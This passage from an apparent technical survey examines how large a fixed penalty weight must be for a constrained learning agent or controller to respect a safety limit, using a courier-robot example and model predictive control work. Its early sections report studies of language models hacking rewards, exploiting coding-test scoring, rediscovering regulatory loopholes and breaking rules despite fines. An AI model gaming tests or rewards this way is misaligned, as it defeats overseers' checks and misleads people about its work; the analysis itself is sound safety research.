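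A safeguard that works on small models may backfire on large ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a family of fine-tuning methods on models that had learned to hack rewards. Hacking decreased in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none on models with 70 billion, where it increased by 23% on average. This reversal shows that a mitigation tested at one size may need retesting at a larger one. It can't be a case of a penalty becoming inexact, because these methods don't penalize hacking.

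### Cheating on tests

Reports of strong models cheating on coding tests show that models find new opportunities to cheat, but they reveal little about the threshold if nobody knows what a model loses by cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.1-Codex exploited the scoring in 70.5% of tasks on the Kernel-Bench benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 84.0%. These rates don't show how large a penalty would have stopped either model.

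Another weakness of comparing models is that they differ in more than capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of V3 with further reinforcement learning. The review treats the difference as suggestive evidence about that training and does not infer a general effect of scale.

The wording of the task can matter as much as any payoff. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents had to follow a specification and pass every test, but one test contradicted the specification. Five models cheated in 88% of episodes. After the experimenters added one sentence to specify which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. The agents could still have cheated, so capability alone does not explain their earlier cheating.

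### Language models with known penalties

Several experiments on language models report the penalty weight, but they usually vary the weight and not the model. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained therapy chatbots with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 on safety violations. The violation rate was 0.43 without a penalty and 0.13 at a weight of 0.1. The designers chose 0.1 because larger weights often destabilised training. *BSO* (2026) varied a safety penalty from 5 to 50 on a model with half a billion parameters. Small values barely improved safety, and results worsened at 40 and above.

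*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) used a hinge-shaped penalty. A fixed weight of 30 brought every response into the safe region, including responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A weight that varied between 3 and 10 left many responses to jailbreaks unsafe. In any of these systems, the same weight may not be large enough for a more capable model. Testing this would require repeating the experiment at several model sizes with the weight and reward scale unchanged.

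*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared model sizes under a penalty on how far a model moved from its starting point, measured as KL divergence. Training with this penalty remained stable at 6.9 billion parameters while the model moved only a short distance, and the paper concludes that the effective allowance for movement varies with model size. This is only indirect evidence about a penalty on unwanted behaviour, because moving away from the starting point is not harmful in itself.

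Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, separately varied a known penalty and the strength of the search. They built simulations of 32 real regulations without the amendments that later closed loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter language model proposed strategies, and a second model scored the outcomes according to fixed rules. In a social media simulation, for example, 1,000 views earned 1 point and an account suspension lost 100. The main measure was recall, the share of the historical amendments whose loopholes the model rediscovered.

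Liu and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but hardly changed recall. This doesn't show that even the largest penalty was below an exactness threshold, because the penalties applied to outcomes such as suspension, and a strategy that technically follows the rules may never trigger them. The training reward also depended on how a strategy's score ranked against those of other attempts, so a larger penalty mattered only if it changed the ranking.

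The comparison of search methods is more informative about capability. Repeatedly prompting the model, without updating its parameters, gave a recall of 42.8%, while reinforcement learning with the same number of attempts gave 61.3%. In the social media simulation, prompting reached a best score of 720, and reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as much, or roughly 18,000. If both strategies had led to a suspended account, a penalty of 2,000 points would have made the prompting strategy unprofitable but removed only a ninth of the reinforcement learning strategy's score. Liu and colleagues do not report that either strategy led to a suspension, but the gap shows how much a stronger search can add to the return that a penalty has to outweigh.

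The researchers also extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five simulations. The model kept finding loopholes, but its scores mostly peaked early. A new loophole raises the threshold only if it offers a larger gain per unit of violation than any other. The researchers banned each loophole once the model had found it, so the later scores don't show what the model could have earned with all of them open.

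Model size made no clear difference. Two models from the same family, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, had recall of 51.9% and 51.6%. Liu and colleagues caution that their results do not establish a scaling law.

A known fine has a predictable effect only if the model weighs it against the gain. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve language models, without further training, to choose a supplier under an environmental rule. The cheapest compliant supplier charged 5,200 dollars and the cheapest non-compliant one charged 2,800, so breaking the rule saved 2,400. One prompt required a certified supplier but mentioned an unlikely audit and a fine of 2,400 dollars. Because the expected fine was less than the saving, a model that only minimised expected spending would have broken the rule. Five models complied every time, while Gemini 3 Flash complied in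 34% of trials, down from 100% when the prompt mentioned no fine.

In another prompt, the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, but certification was described as not mandatory. Compliance was now cheaper on average, yet Gemini 3 Flash complied in only 18% of trials. Model size did not predict compliance either. With the small fine, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) complied in 84% of trials and Gemma 4 (31 billion) in 48%. The models responded to the wording as well as the money, so a threshold calculated from prices alone would not have predicted which models broke the rule.

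## Why violations can begin without warning, and what can be measured

When the penalty is exact and the agent optimises well, the robot's average time in hazard zones stays at the limit until the threshold passes the penalty weight. In many tasks, the average then jumps. An operator who can't calculate the threshold therefore can't rely on a gradual rise in the average as a warning to increase the weight in time.

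### Why the cost record does not show the margin

The table shows four cities in which the courier can take the safe route or shortcut A, which includes 2 minutes in a hazard zone. The hinge penalty has a weight of 3, and the limit is 0.5 minutes.

| Safe route pays | Shortcut pays | Threshold κ* | Margin κ/κ* | Average minutes | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 10.20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 10.05 |
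| 10.00 | 14.00 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 11.00 |
| 10.00 | 15.80 | 2.9 | 1.03 | 0.5 | 11.45 |
| 11.40 | 11.60 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 11.45 |

The robot takes the shortcut on a quarter of its deliveries in every city, because any threshold between 0 and 3 makes the limit the most profitable place to stop. The weight would become too small in the third city if the shortcut paid 25 cents more, but in the first city only if it paid over 5.80 euros more. The average return doesn't reveal the difference either, since the robot earns 11.45 euros in both the third and fourth cities.

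The record is just as uninformative if the designer varies the weight and keeps the city the same. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) tested a method with a fixed penalty factor. When the factor was too small, the cost sometimes failed to converge. Once it was large enough, the learning curves were almost identical, so a designer could not tell from one of them whether the factor was barely sufficient or far larger than necessary.

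Designers also have a reason to keep the margin small. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) notes that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical difficulties, and suggests choosing the smallest penalty that still enforces the constraint. A designer who managed this would record no violations and have a margin barely above 1.

One clue in the record is whether the agent's cost stays below the limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard complementary slackness rule, under which a constraint has a positive multiplier only if the cost is at its limit. So if a well-trained agent stays below the limit under a hinge penalty, incurring more cost would not increase its return, and if extra cost brings diminishing returns, the threshold for the penalty weight is zero.

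Suppose shortcut A had paid only 9 euros during training. The robot would never have used it and would have spent no time in the hazard zone, whether the penalty weight was 3, 0.01 or zero. Even years of such data would not show whether a weight of 3 could restrain the robot if the shortcut became profitable.

An agent may also keep its cost low by doing very little. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated drivers with extra rewards from a model that compares images with text. In the hardest of three traffic settings, the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the limit fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the new drivers' episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the standard method. On a simulated racetrack, no policy completed the route, and costs were lower largely because the drivers covered less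 distance. Such results provide little evidence about the penalty weight that a driver able to finish the course would need.

### When violations start with a jump

The jump comes from the linear programme behind every finite constrained decision process. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives this programme in full. A hinge penalty keeps it linear because the excess cost can be added as a variable. The possible solutions then form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, at least one of which is optimal.

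If only the rewards change, the corners stay where they are. The agent's policy stays at the same corner, and its cost is unchanged, until another corner has a higher penalised return. For the courier robot in the original city, the policy at one corner uses shortcut A on a quarter of deliveries, and the policy at another uses it on all of them. Raising A's pay from 15.90 to 16.10 euros raises the threshold from 2.95 to 3.05, and the retrained robot's average rises from 0.5 to 2 minutes.

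With more routes, the same total increase can come in several smaller jumps. In the city with the market, underpass and quarry, the limit is 2 minutes and the weight is 8. If all rewards rise steadily, the robot stays at 2 minutes until they have risen by a third. It then uses the underpass every day and averages 3 minutes. When rewards reach about 2.67 times their original level, the quarry becomes worthwhile and the average jumps to 5 minutes. A city with hundreds of slightly different shortcuts would have so many small jumps that the increase would look smooth.

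Abrupt changes also occurred in the capability experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Pan and colleagues point out that such changes make machine-learning systems hard to monitor, because the behaviour of weaker agents is a poor guide to what stronger ones will do. They propose a benchmark task for detecting aberrant policies, along with several simple detectors. Such a detector could help operators respond sooner after an abrupt change, but it detects policies that have already gone wrong, so it would not measure how close a compliant agent is to the threshold.

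### When violations grow gradually

In other problems, each further unit of violation reduces the loss a little less than the one before. Suppose a robot works best at speed θ, but the speed limit is 1. It chooses its speed z to minimise the loss ½(z − θ)² subject to z ≤ 1.

When θ is above 1, the best permitted speed is 1. At that speed, going slightly faster reduces the loss at a rate of θ − 1, which is the multiplier. With a hinge penalty of weight 2.5, the robot minimises

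½(z − θ)² + 2.5·max(0, z − 1).

Above the limit, the slope of this expression is z − θ + 2.5. The robot therefore stays within the limit until θ reaches 3.5, and for larger θ it chooses z = θ − 2.5.

| Best speed for the work, θ | Multiplier | Chosen speed | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.4 | 2.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Here too, an operator cannot foresee violations from the speed record, because it is the same at θ = 2 and θ = 3.4. But the first violations are small, so an operator who checks for violations regularly may be able to respond before they become serious.

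The growth of violations depends on the curvature of the loss. If the loss is ½a(z − θ)², the threshold is κ* = a(θ − 1), and once κ* exceeds the weight κ, the violation is (κ* − κ)/a. If the threshold exceeds the weight by 0.1, the violation is 0.1 when a = 1 and 10 when a = 0.01. A nearly straight trade-off between return and cost therefore behaves almost like the courier's jump.

The shape of that trade-off varies between standard test tasks. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) plotted the best return against cost for eight tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the extended version of their study of fixed multipliers. In the Button task, the slope is roughly constant, so if the threshold rose slightly above the weight, the cost could increase a lot. In the Circle task, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and much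 flatter beyond it. If the limit were 10 and the weight became slightly too small, the cost would probably rise to around 20 and stay there.

Differences between training runs may also give a warning. In the four speed tasks, Spoor and colleagues used a cost limit of 400 and trained ten agents with a fixed multiplier close to the threshold. The standard deviation of their costs ranged from 199 to 428, compared with 35 to 191 when the program adjusted the multiplier by gradient ascent. One would expect a wide spread near the threshold, where policies with very different costs have similar penalised returns. But unstable training can produce the same spread, so an operator would need to know how much runs differ when the margin is large.

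### Randomised policies give some warning

Many training programs reward the agent for keeping its choices random. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, which is highest when every option is equally likely and zero when the agent always makes the same choice. This reward, called an entropy bonus, makes the courier's jump less abrupt.

Suppose the robot has only the safe route, which pays 10 euros, and shortcut B, which takes 2 minutes in the hazard zone. The limit is 0.5 minutes, the weight is 3 and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. Let r be B's pay and p the share of deliveries that use it. Above the limit, raising p adds r − 10 euros of income per unit of p and 6 euros in fines. It also changes the entropy at a rate of ln((1 − p)/p). These effects balance when

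p = 1/(1 + e^(16 − r)).

At a share of 25%, the entropy term is ln 3, or about 1.1. The robot therefore begins to exceed the limit when B pays about 14.90 euros, which is 1.10 euros less than without the bonus.

| B pays | Threshold κ* without bonus | Minutes without bonus | Share of B with bonus | Minutes with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.00 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 15.00 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.54 |
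| 15.50 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 38% | 0.76 |
| 16.00 | 3 | 0.5 to 2 (tie) | 50% | 1.00 |
| 17.00 | 3.5 | 2 | 73% | 1.46 |

Violations therefore don't always start without warning. The bonus makes the objective curved, and it raises the gain from the first violations because using B more often also makes the robot's choices more random. An operator who noticed the average rising at 15.50 euros could act before the robot started using B for most deliveries.

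The earliest violations are hard to notice. Each delivery spends either 0 or 2 minutes in the zone, so the average over a short period varies a lot by chance. At 15 euros, the true average is only 0.04 minutes above the limit. The operator would need about 2,000 deliveries for that excess to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 60 at 15.50 euros.

A smaller bonus gives less warning. With a weight of 0.1, the robot would stay at the limit until B paid about 15.89 euros and would use B on 73% of its deliveries at 16.10. Some programs omit the bonus, as Spoor and colleagues did in their experiments. Testing with deterministic actions, as Tetteh and Fleming did with their drivers, can also hide the gradual change. If the courier always took its most likely route during tests, it would average no time in the zone at 15.90 euros and 2 minutes at 16.10.

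For a randomised policy, the spread of costs shows how much a small change in the weight would affect the average cost. Kwon and colleagues prove a version of this for their method, which makes costly actions less likely without retraining. If the agent's history stays fixed, the expected predicted cost falls as the multiplier rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost. The same rule holds above the limit for the courier with the entropy bonus. At 16 euros the variance is 1, so lowering the weight from 3 to 2.9 raises the average by about 0.1 minutes. A deterministic policy has no variance, so the rule predicts no change even if the policy is about to jump. Kwon and colleagues also caution that the actual cost of an episode may not fall, since different actions lead to different histories.

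Imperfect training can also produce early violations. If the robot's penalised return is 0.3 euros below the best possible, the bound from the exactness proof allows a violation of up to 0.3 minutes when the threshold is 2, 0.6 when it is 2.5, and 1.5 when it is 2.8. The robot may instead lose the 0.3 euros by being too cautious. Still, if small violations become more common while the training procedure stays the same, the operator has a reason to measure the threshold.

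### Lowering the weight on a copy

The most direct way to measure the margin is to train copies of the agent with smaller penalty weights until one exceeds the limit. If a copy of the courier complies at 2.25 but not at 1.875, the threshold is between those values, and training more copies at successive midpoints narrows the range. The margin is the original weight divided by the estimated threshold.

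Every trial weight requires at least one full training run, and usually several. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes a similar search for a classifier's penalty that required solving the full problem seven times. According to the paper, the outcome often depends nonlinearly on the weight, so the result at one weight doesn't reliably predict the result at the next. Spoor and colleagues used about 23 core-hours per run. At that rate, testing seven weights with ten random seeds each would take about 1,600 core-hours for a single task, and their sweep of 25 weights took about 5,750.

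Unless some of the copies break the limit, the search gives only an upper bound on the threshold. Because the search needs these violations, an operator should run it in a simulator, and the estimate is only as good as the simulator's model of routes, rewards and hazards. A copy may also comply at a low weight because its training failed to find a violation whose reward exceeds the penalty. Starting some runs from a policy that already violates the limit helps to detect this.

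### Relaxing the limit slightly

Training a copy with a slightly looser limit gives a direct estimate of the multiplier. If the courier's limit rises from 0.5 to 0.6 minutes, its best return rises from 11 to 11.20 euros. Dividing the 0.20 euro gain by the extra 0.1 minutes gives an estimated multiplier, and so a threshold, of 2 euros per minute. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls the multiplier a shadow price and gives a similar example, in which a multiplier of 2 means that loosening a bound by 0.01 improves the optimum by about 0.02.

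That text also notes that the multiplier predicts the change in the best achievable performance. The old policy's performance may not change. A courier that kept its old policy would earn the same 11 euros under either limit, so an operator who tested only that policy would wrongly estimate a threshold of zero.

This method needs only two training conditions and adds little cost, but its estimates are noisy. In the Goal task, agents with fixed multipliers had about 18 more points of return and 17 more units of cost at the looser limit, or roughly 1.06 points per unit. Near that limit, returns had a standard deviation of 0.92 between runs. If the local slope matched that average, relaxing the limit by one unit and training ten agents under each limit would give an estimate of 1.06 with a standard error of about 0.41.

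A larger relaxation reduces the relative noise but tends to underestimate the threshold, because each further unit of relaxation adds less return. If the operator raised the courier's limit from 0.5 to 3 minutes, the robot's return would rise by 3 euros and the estimate would be 1.2. A small relaxation can also miss a profitable violation that can't be made in small steps. For a courier that must use one route for all its deliveries, relaxing the limit by 0.1 minutes doesn't increase the return, even though the threshold is about 2.67.

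### Running dual ascent on a copy

An operator can also let a program search for the multiplier by dual ascent, which raises λ while the copy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it while the cost is below the limit. In the courier's training city, a perfect optimiser takes the shortcut every time when λ is below 2 and never when it is above 2. If each update adds 0.1 times the excess cost to λ, then λ rises by 0.15 after a violation and falls by 0.05 after a day without shortcuts, so it ends up moving between about 1.95 and 2.15.

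In larger tasks, these swings can make a single reading of λ misleading. Stooke and colleagues show that λ and the cost can oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. λ keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks when the cost falls back to the limit. Averaging λ over several complete cycles gives a better estimate than its final value, and updating it slowly reduces the swings.

A multiplier λ can be used as an estimate of the threshold only once it stops rising. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the controller at first followed demand closely and violated its temperature constraints. It began to satisfy them as its multipliers grew during training, so estimates taken early would have been too low. If no policy can satisfy the constraints, λ rises indefinitely.

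This method may need only one long run, but the copy breaks the limit whenever λ falls too low. Starting λ well above the expected threshold avoids a long initial period of violations. With the gradient rescaling that Spoor and colleagues use, the equivalent weight in the original units is λβ, where β is the size of the reward gradient divided by the size of the cost gradient. The operator must then compare λβ, rather than λ alone, with a weight from an ordinary reward function, or the margin will be wrong.

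### Comparing violating and compliant actions

The easiest method requires no new training. Many safe learning algorithms already train one network to predict future reward and another to predict the future total of the quantity the constraint limits. At the courier's limit, replacing one safe delivery with a trip through shortcut A adds 4 euros of income and 6 euros in fines, a net loss of 2 euros for 2 minutes. The weight therefore exceeds the threshold by 1 euro a minute. If the shortcut's pay rose to 15.80 euros, the predicted loss would shrink to 0.20 euros while the robot's behaviour stayed the same. An operator could track the predicted loss without letting the robot commit any violations.

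A compliant agent rarely takes the actions in question, so its networks have little data on them. If only collisions incur a cost, the networks may learn nothing about a new hazard until the agent hits it. One-step predictions are even less useful, because a turn may have no immediate cost but lead into a hazard zone later.

Comparing single actions also misses violations that increase reward only as part of a longer plan. Suppose a forbidden shortcut requires two left turns, and the current policy always goes straight at the second crossing. Turning left at the first crossing then seems to waste time, even though the robot would get more reward by turning left at both. A planner can avoid this mistake by searching complete routes, as long as its model includes the shortcut.

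### Multipliers as risk indicators

Researchers already use multipliers to identify where a constraint is hard to satisfy. Ma and colleagues train a network to estimate a separate multiplier for each state. As in the work on motion planning for autonomous cars, they treat very large values as a sign that no policy can comply. Their example is emergency braking. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, no policy can prevent a collision, and dual ascent keeps raising the multiplier for that state.

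In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose using a multiplier network for safety monitoring. They mapped the multipliers at different positions and speeds in a task where a robot must reach a target without touching obstacles. At higher speeds, the multipliers rose around the obstacles, because the robot needed more distance to brake, and fell inside them, because it would leave sooner. A multiplier network trained with Ma and colleagues' method rated nearly every position as high-risk at high speed. Zhang and colleagues describe their multipliers as well calibrated, including at speeds the robot rarely reached in training. Their evidence is that the maps look physically sensible, which is weaker than a comparison of predicted and actual violations.

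Tests in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, are more quantitative. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) predicts multipliers for unseen images of handwritten digits. When the researchers solved the problem again with constraints for new groups of images, imposing the constraints increased the loss more for groups with larger predicted multipliers. The predictions identified active constraints better than they ranked all the images, because most multipliers were close to zero. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses large multipliers to decide which constraints to relax. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) cautions that the true multipliers can be hard to evaluate and that classical bounds on their size are often too loose to be informative.

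A monitor for a fixed weight would need to compare the weight with these multipliers, and no published system appears to do so. Other warning signals can't be assumed to work either. Tetteh and Fleming checked their image model's scores over the 40 steps before a collision and found that none rose. Even a score that predicted individual collisions would not show how much more reward would make collisions worthwhile.

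### Opportunities the agent has not found

All these methods measure the threshold for one agent under one set of conditions. If a courier often fails in the half-finished tunnel, an accurate measurement of 2 does not show that practice could raise its threshold to 4, unless the copy practises too.

Repeated measurements can reveal a steady trend. If monthly estimates were 2, 2.3 and 2.6, an operator using a penalty weight of 3 would expect the estimates to exceed it in less than two months. The operator could not use them to predict a shortcut that appeared overnight.

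An operator can get an earlier warning by giving the copy more training, a larger network or better sensors than the robot in service. If a copy with twice the training has a threshold of 4, a weight of 3 may become too small as the robot improves. If the copy's threshold is still 2, the weight may be safe for some time, but a stronger search could find a violation that the copy missed.

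## Choosing one fixed weight for a whole range of conditions

Instead of measuring the threshold again and again, a designer can look for one weight that is large enough under every condition the agent may meet. If 𝓔 stands for the set of those conditions, the weight has to satisfy

κ > κ*(E) for every E in 𝓔.

A fixed weight has to exceed the highest threshold in the whole range of conditions, even if the condition that produces it is rare. For the courier, closing the bridge raises the threshold from 2 to 5 euros a minute, and so does mastering the tunnel. A weight of 6 is enough for either change alone. But if both happen, each tunnel trip earns 16 euros more than the safe route and spends 2 minutes in the hazard zone, so the threshold rises to 8. The designer therefore has to consider combinations of changes as well, and there are soon too many to check one at a time.

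### A bound from one compliant policy

The designer doesn't need the exact threshold in each condition, only a number that the threshold never exceeds. Any policy that stays strictly below the cost limit supplies one. Call this policy π̄, let s = d − J_C(π̄) be the slack it leaves, and let R_max be the highest expected return of any policy, compliant or not. Then

κ* ≤ (R_max − J_R(π̄)) / (d − J_C(π̄)).

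The proof mixes two policies. Take a policy that earns v(u) and exceeds the limit by at most u. Before each run, the agent draws lots, following that policy with probability s/(s + u) and π̄ otherwise. The slack then offsets the excess on average, so the mixture complies with the limit, and it can't earn more than v(0), the best return within the limit:

v(0) ≥ [s·v(u) + u·J_R(π̄)] / (s + u).

Rearranging this gives

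(v(u) − v(0))/u ≤ (v(0) − J_R(π̄))/s.

The left-hand side is the gain per unit of violation, and κ* is its least upper bound. The right-hand side does not depend on u, so it is at least κ*. Since v(0) is at most R_max, replacing v(0) with R_max gives the bound.

In the city where shortcut B earns 18 euros for 2 minutes, the safe route earns 10 euros and leaves the whole half-minute allowance unused. The bound is (18 − 10)/0.5 = 16 euros a minute, four times the true threshold of 4. All of the excess comes from using the highest possible return, R_max, instead of the best compliant return, v(0), which is 12 euros and would give (12 − 10)/0.5 = 4. Zangwill's 1967 formula uses the best compliant return but adds 1 to the numerator, which gives 6. To know the best compliant return in every condition, a designer would have to solve every constrained problem, but they may be able to read the highest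 possible return from a price list.

The bound extends to a range of conditions. Suppose that no policy earns more than M, and that in every condition some policy earns at least m and leaves slack of at least s. Any weight above (M − m)/s is then exact across the range, even if the compliant policy differs from one condition to the next. If no delivery pays more than 20 euros, and the robot can always refuse a delivery, earning nothing and leaving slack of 0.5, a weight above 20/0.5 = 40 is enough. This covers the closed bridge, shortcut B, the tunnel at any success rate, and shortcuts not yet discovered.

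This weight still enforces the limit when a shortcut is very quick, even though the gain per minute grows as the shortcut gets shorter. A shortcut that takes less than half a minute never breaks the limit, even if the robot uses it every time. One that takes 0.51 minutes and pays 20 euros gains at most 20/0.51, or about 39 euros a minute.

In long tasks, the bound can be very high. If an agent can earn up to 1 unit of reward per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its return can approach 100. With a cost limit of 0.5 and a compliant policy that earns no reward and incurs no cost, the bound is 200, although in practice the agent may gain little reward from incurring extra cost.

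Belouadah and colleagues keep the Lagrange multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum in their analysis. The bound is one way to choose that maximum for the exact constrained problem.

### Changes that void the bound

The weight of 40 depends on the highest pay being 20 euros, and on the fact that refusing a delivery never loses money and leaves half a minute of slack. The bound rises to 80 if rewards double or if the operator tightens the limit to a quarter of a minute. If the robot has to spend 0.4 minutes crossing a building site even when it refuses a delivery, only 0.1 minutes of slack remain and the bound rises to 200. If no policy leaves any slack, the formula gives no finite bound.

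If M is a true ceiling on what any agent could earn, the bound still holds when the agent becomes more skilled. It may fail if the designer took M from the best training run, since a later version of the agent can earn more. If the detector is faulty, the weight still enforces the limit on the minutes the detector registers, but not on the actual minutes.

The proof also assumes the agent can mix policies. Suppose the courier has to use one route for all its deliveries. The safe route earns 10 euros, and a new route earns 20 but takes 0.6 minutes. Switching to the new route earns 10 euros more and exceeds the limit by only 0.1 minutes, so the threshold is 100 and a weight of 40 fails. If the courier could mix the two routes, the threshold would be 10/0.6, about 17. A neural network that can't represent such mixtures may have the same problem.

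### How control engineers cover every state

Model predictive control requires a weight that works for a range of conditions even if the machine and its surroundings never change, because the threshold varies with the state. In *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023) treat the current state as a parameter of the problem. They divide the constraints into hard ones, which the controller may never relax, and soft ones, which it may break for a penalty. Hard constraints typically concern safety, stability and motor strength, while soft ones concern comfort and performance. Control engineers who follow this practice don't rely on a penalty for safety, unlike designers who penalise collisions in reinforcement learning.

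For any one state from which the controller can meet the constraints, some finite weight is exact. Falsone and colleagues report that Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) extended this guarantee in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* by requiring one weight to be large enough at every such state. Their procedure for finding a weight goes through every possible combination of active constraints, those whose limits the solution reaches.

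When the dynamics are linear and the objective is quadratic, these combinations help because the best plan and its multipliers are linear functions of the state, plus a constant, as long as the same constraints stay active. The largest multiplier in each region of states therefore lies at the region's edge, and a linear programme can find it.

The number of possible combinations of active limits makes the method difficult, and Kerrigan and Maciejowski themselves judged it computationally intensive. A three-step plan with one motor and four limits per step has 12 limits. At most three are normally active at once, which allows up to 299 combinations. A ten-step plan allows about 1.2 billion, though many can't occur. An engineer can also use a mixed-integer solver for the whole search, with a yes-or-no variable for each constraint, but the problem still gets harder as the plan gets longer.

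### How the weight grows with the range

A worked example in *Model Predictive Control with Prioritised Actuators*, by Gallieri and Maciejowski, shows how much a wider range of conditions can raise the weight. Their penalty discourages the controller from using auxiliary actuators, which they want left idle while the control error is small. The mathematics is the same as for a penalty on breaking a safety limit, with zero use of the auxiliary actuators as the constraint.

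For a system with two state variables, they first looked for a weight that keeps the auxiliary actuator idle while both variables lie between −5 and 5. The largest multiplier over that region was 7.75. When they extended the region to 10 in one variable and 8 in the other, it rose to 13.07. No other constraint was active in either case, so the multipliers grew in proportion to the distance from the target. Their theorem allows a weight equal to the largest multiplier. This is safe here because the objective is strictly convex and so has only one minimum, which rules out the ties that make the penalty inexact in the courier's task.

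Beyond some point, increasing the weight has no further effect. In another of their examples, a single state x stays constant unless the controller acts. The region where the controller does nothing grows steadily with the weight until the weight reaches about 11, then stops growing. The threshold above which the controller does nothing at state x works out to about 7.24 times the size of x. A hard constraint also requires the plan to end within 1.618 of the target, and at that distance the threshold is about 11.7. Farther away, doing nothing would break the hard constraint, so the controller has to act whatever the weight.

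Gallieri and Maciejowski also simulated a Boeing 747, with the spoilers (panels on the wings) as auxiliary actuators. The spoilers stayed at zero when the pilot asked for a roll rate of 3 degrees per second and came into use at 6. At 10 degrees per second, they extended by less than 15 degrees and for no longer than 1.5 seconds at a time. The designers want the penalty to stop holding the spoilers at zero outside the chosen range, but the same behaviour would have been a failure if the penalty had protected people from a hazard.

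Losing an actuator also changes the range of conditions. In *An exact penalty-function approach to proactive fault-tolerant economic MPC*, Knudsen, Brusevold and Foss (2017) design a controller for systems with an actuator that is beginning to fail. It uses an exact penalty to steer the system, as fast as possible, into a set of states where it will remain stable without that actuator. Because the system is linear, they can compute a lower bound on the weight. *Proactive Actuator Fault-Tolerance in Economic MPC for Nonlinear Process Plants* (2016) also provides a lower bound and tests the scheme on a simulated chemical reactor. Its controller moves the plant to a steady state that doesn't need the suspect actuator, so engineers can repair it without shutting the plant down. A bound for one set of working actuators may not hold for another, because a fault changes both what the plant can do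 and the states from which it can meet the constraint.

### Letting the weight grow without limit

Sometimes no finite weight works for every state. In an example from Falsone and colleagues, a controller must bring a moving object to rest at the origin. At each step, the position changes by the current velocity, and the controller can change the velocity by at most 1. A soft constraint keeps the velocity between −1 and 1. The controller plans three steps ahead and minimises the squared distances from the origin plus a small term for effort.

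Suppose the object is p units from the origin, with p at least 3, and is moving towards it at the maximum permitted speed. Going slightly faster at the first step brings the object closer at the second and third steps, where it would otherwise be p − 2 and p − 3 units away. The gain per unit of excess speed is 2(p − 2) + 2(p − 3), or 4p − 10, so the threshold for the weight is 30 at a distance of 10 and 390 at a distance of 100. Since the problem doesn't limit the distance, any finite weight is too small when the object is far enough away.

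Falsone and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by working out what the controller would do as the weight grows without limit. They prove that it would first minimize the total violation of the soft constraints and then, among the plans that achieve that minimum, pick the one with the lowest original cost. This solves the original constrained problem when the controller can satisfy the soft constraints, and still gives it a sensible action when it can't.

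To compute this, they treat the weight as one more parameter alongside the state. The solution then consists of finitely many regions, each with a linear rule for the plan. They keep only the regions that extend to infinitely large weights. In those regions, the rule can't depend on the weight, because the hard constraints confine the plan to a bounded set, and a plan that changed linearly with the weight would eventually leave it. The final controller is a stored table of these rules, so it contains no penalty weight.

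They tested the table on the moving-object example. From a position of −2.5 and a velocity of −1.5, where the controller can comply, the object followed the same path for 20 steps under the table as under the original constrained controller. They then started it at −5 with a velocity of 4.5. The controller can comply only if the speed is at most 2, so it had to brake first. Violations were unavoidable for the first three steps, and from the fourth the controller again followed the original optimal policy. The path matched the one they got by minimising the violation first and the cost second.

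The drawback is a larger table. In the worst case, the upper limit on the number of regions grows by a factor that depends on how many constraints are soft. In this small example, which has six, the factor is 924.

*An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* (2004) also separates the two tasks. The controller first checks whether it can satisfy the constraints, then solves a control problem that takes the result into account. If the penalty's linear term is too small, the penalty may no longer be exact, but simply using a huge weight is not a good solution either, because the paper's example shows that a large term can harm the system's behavior.

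### What a learned agent lacks

These methods depend on knowing the problem in advance. The engineer has equations for the dynamics, an objective and limits of a convenient form, and a set of states to cover. A learned agent usually has only samples of its environment, and its neural network does not divide the possible conditions into a manageable number of regions. The courier's relevant conditions also include future street maps, prices and skills, which nobody can write down as a vector with known bounds.

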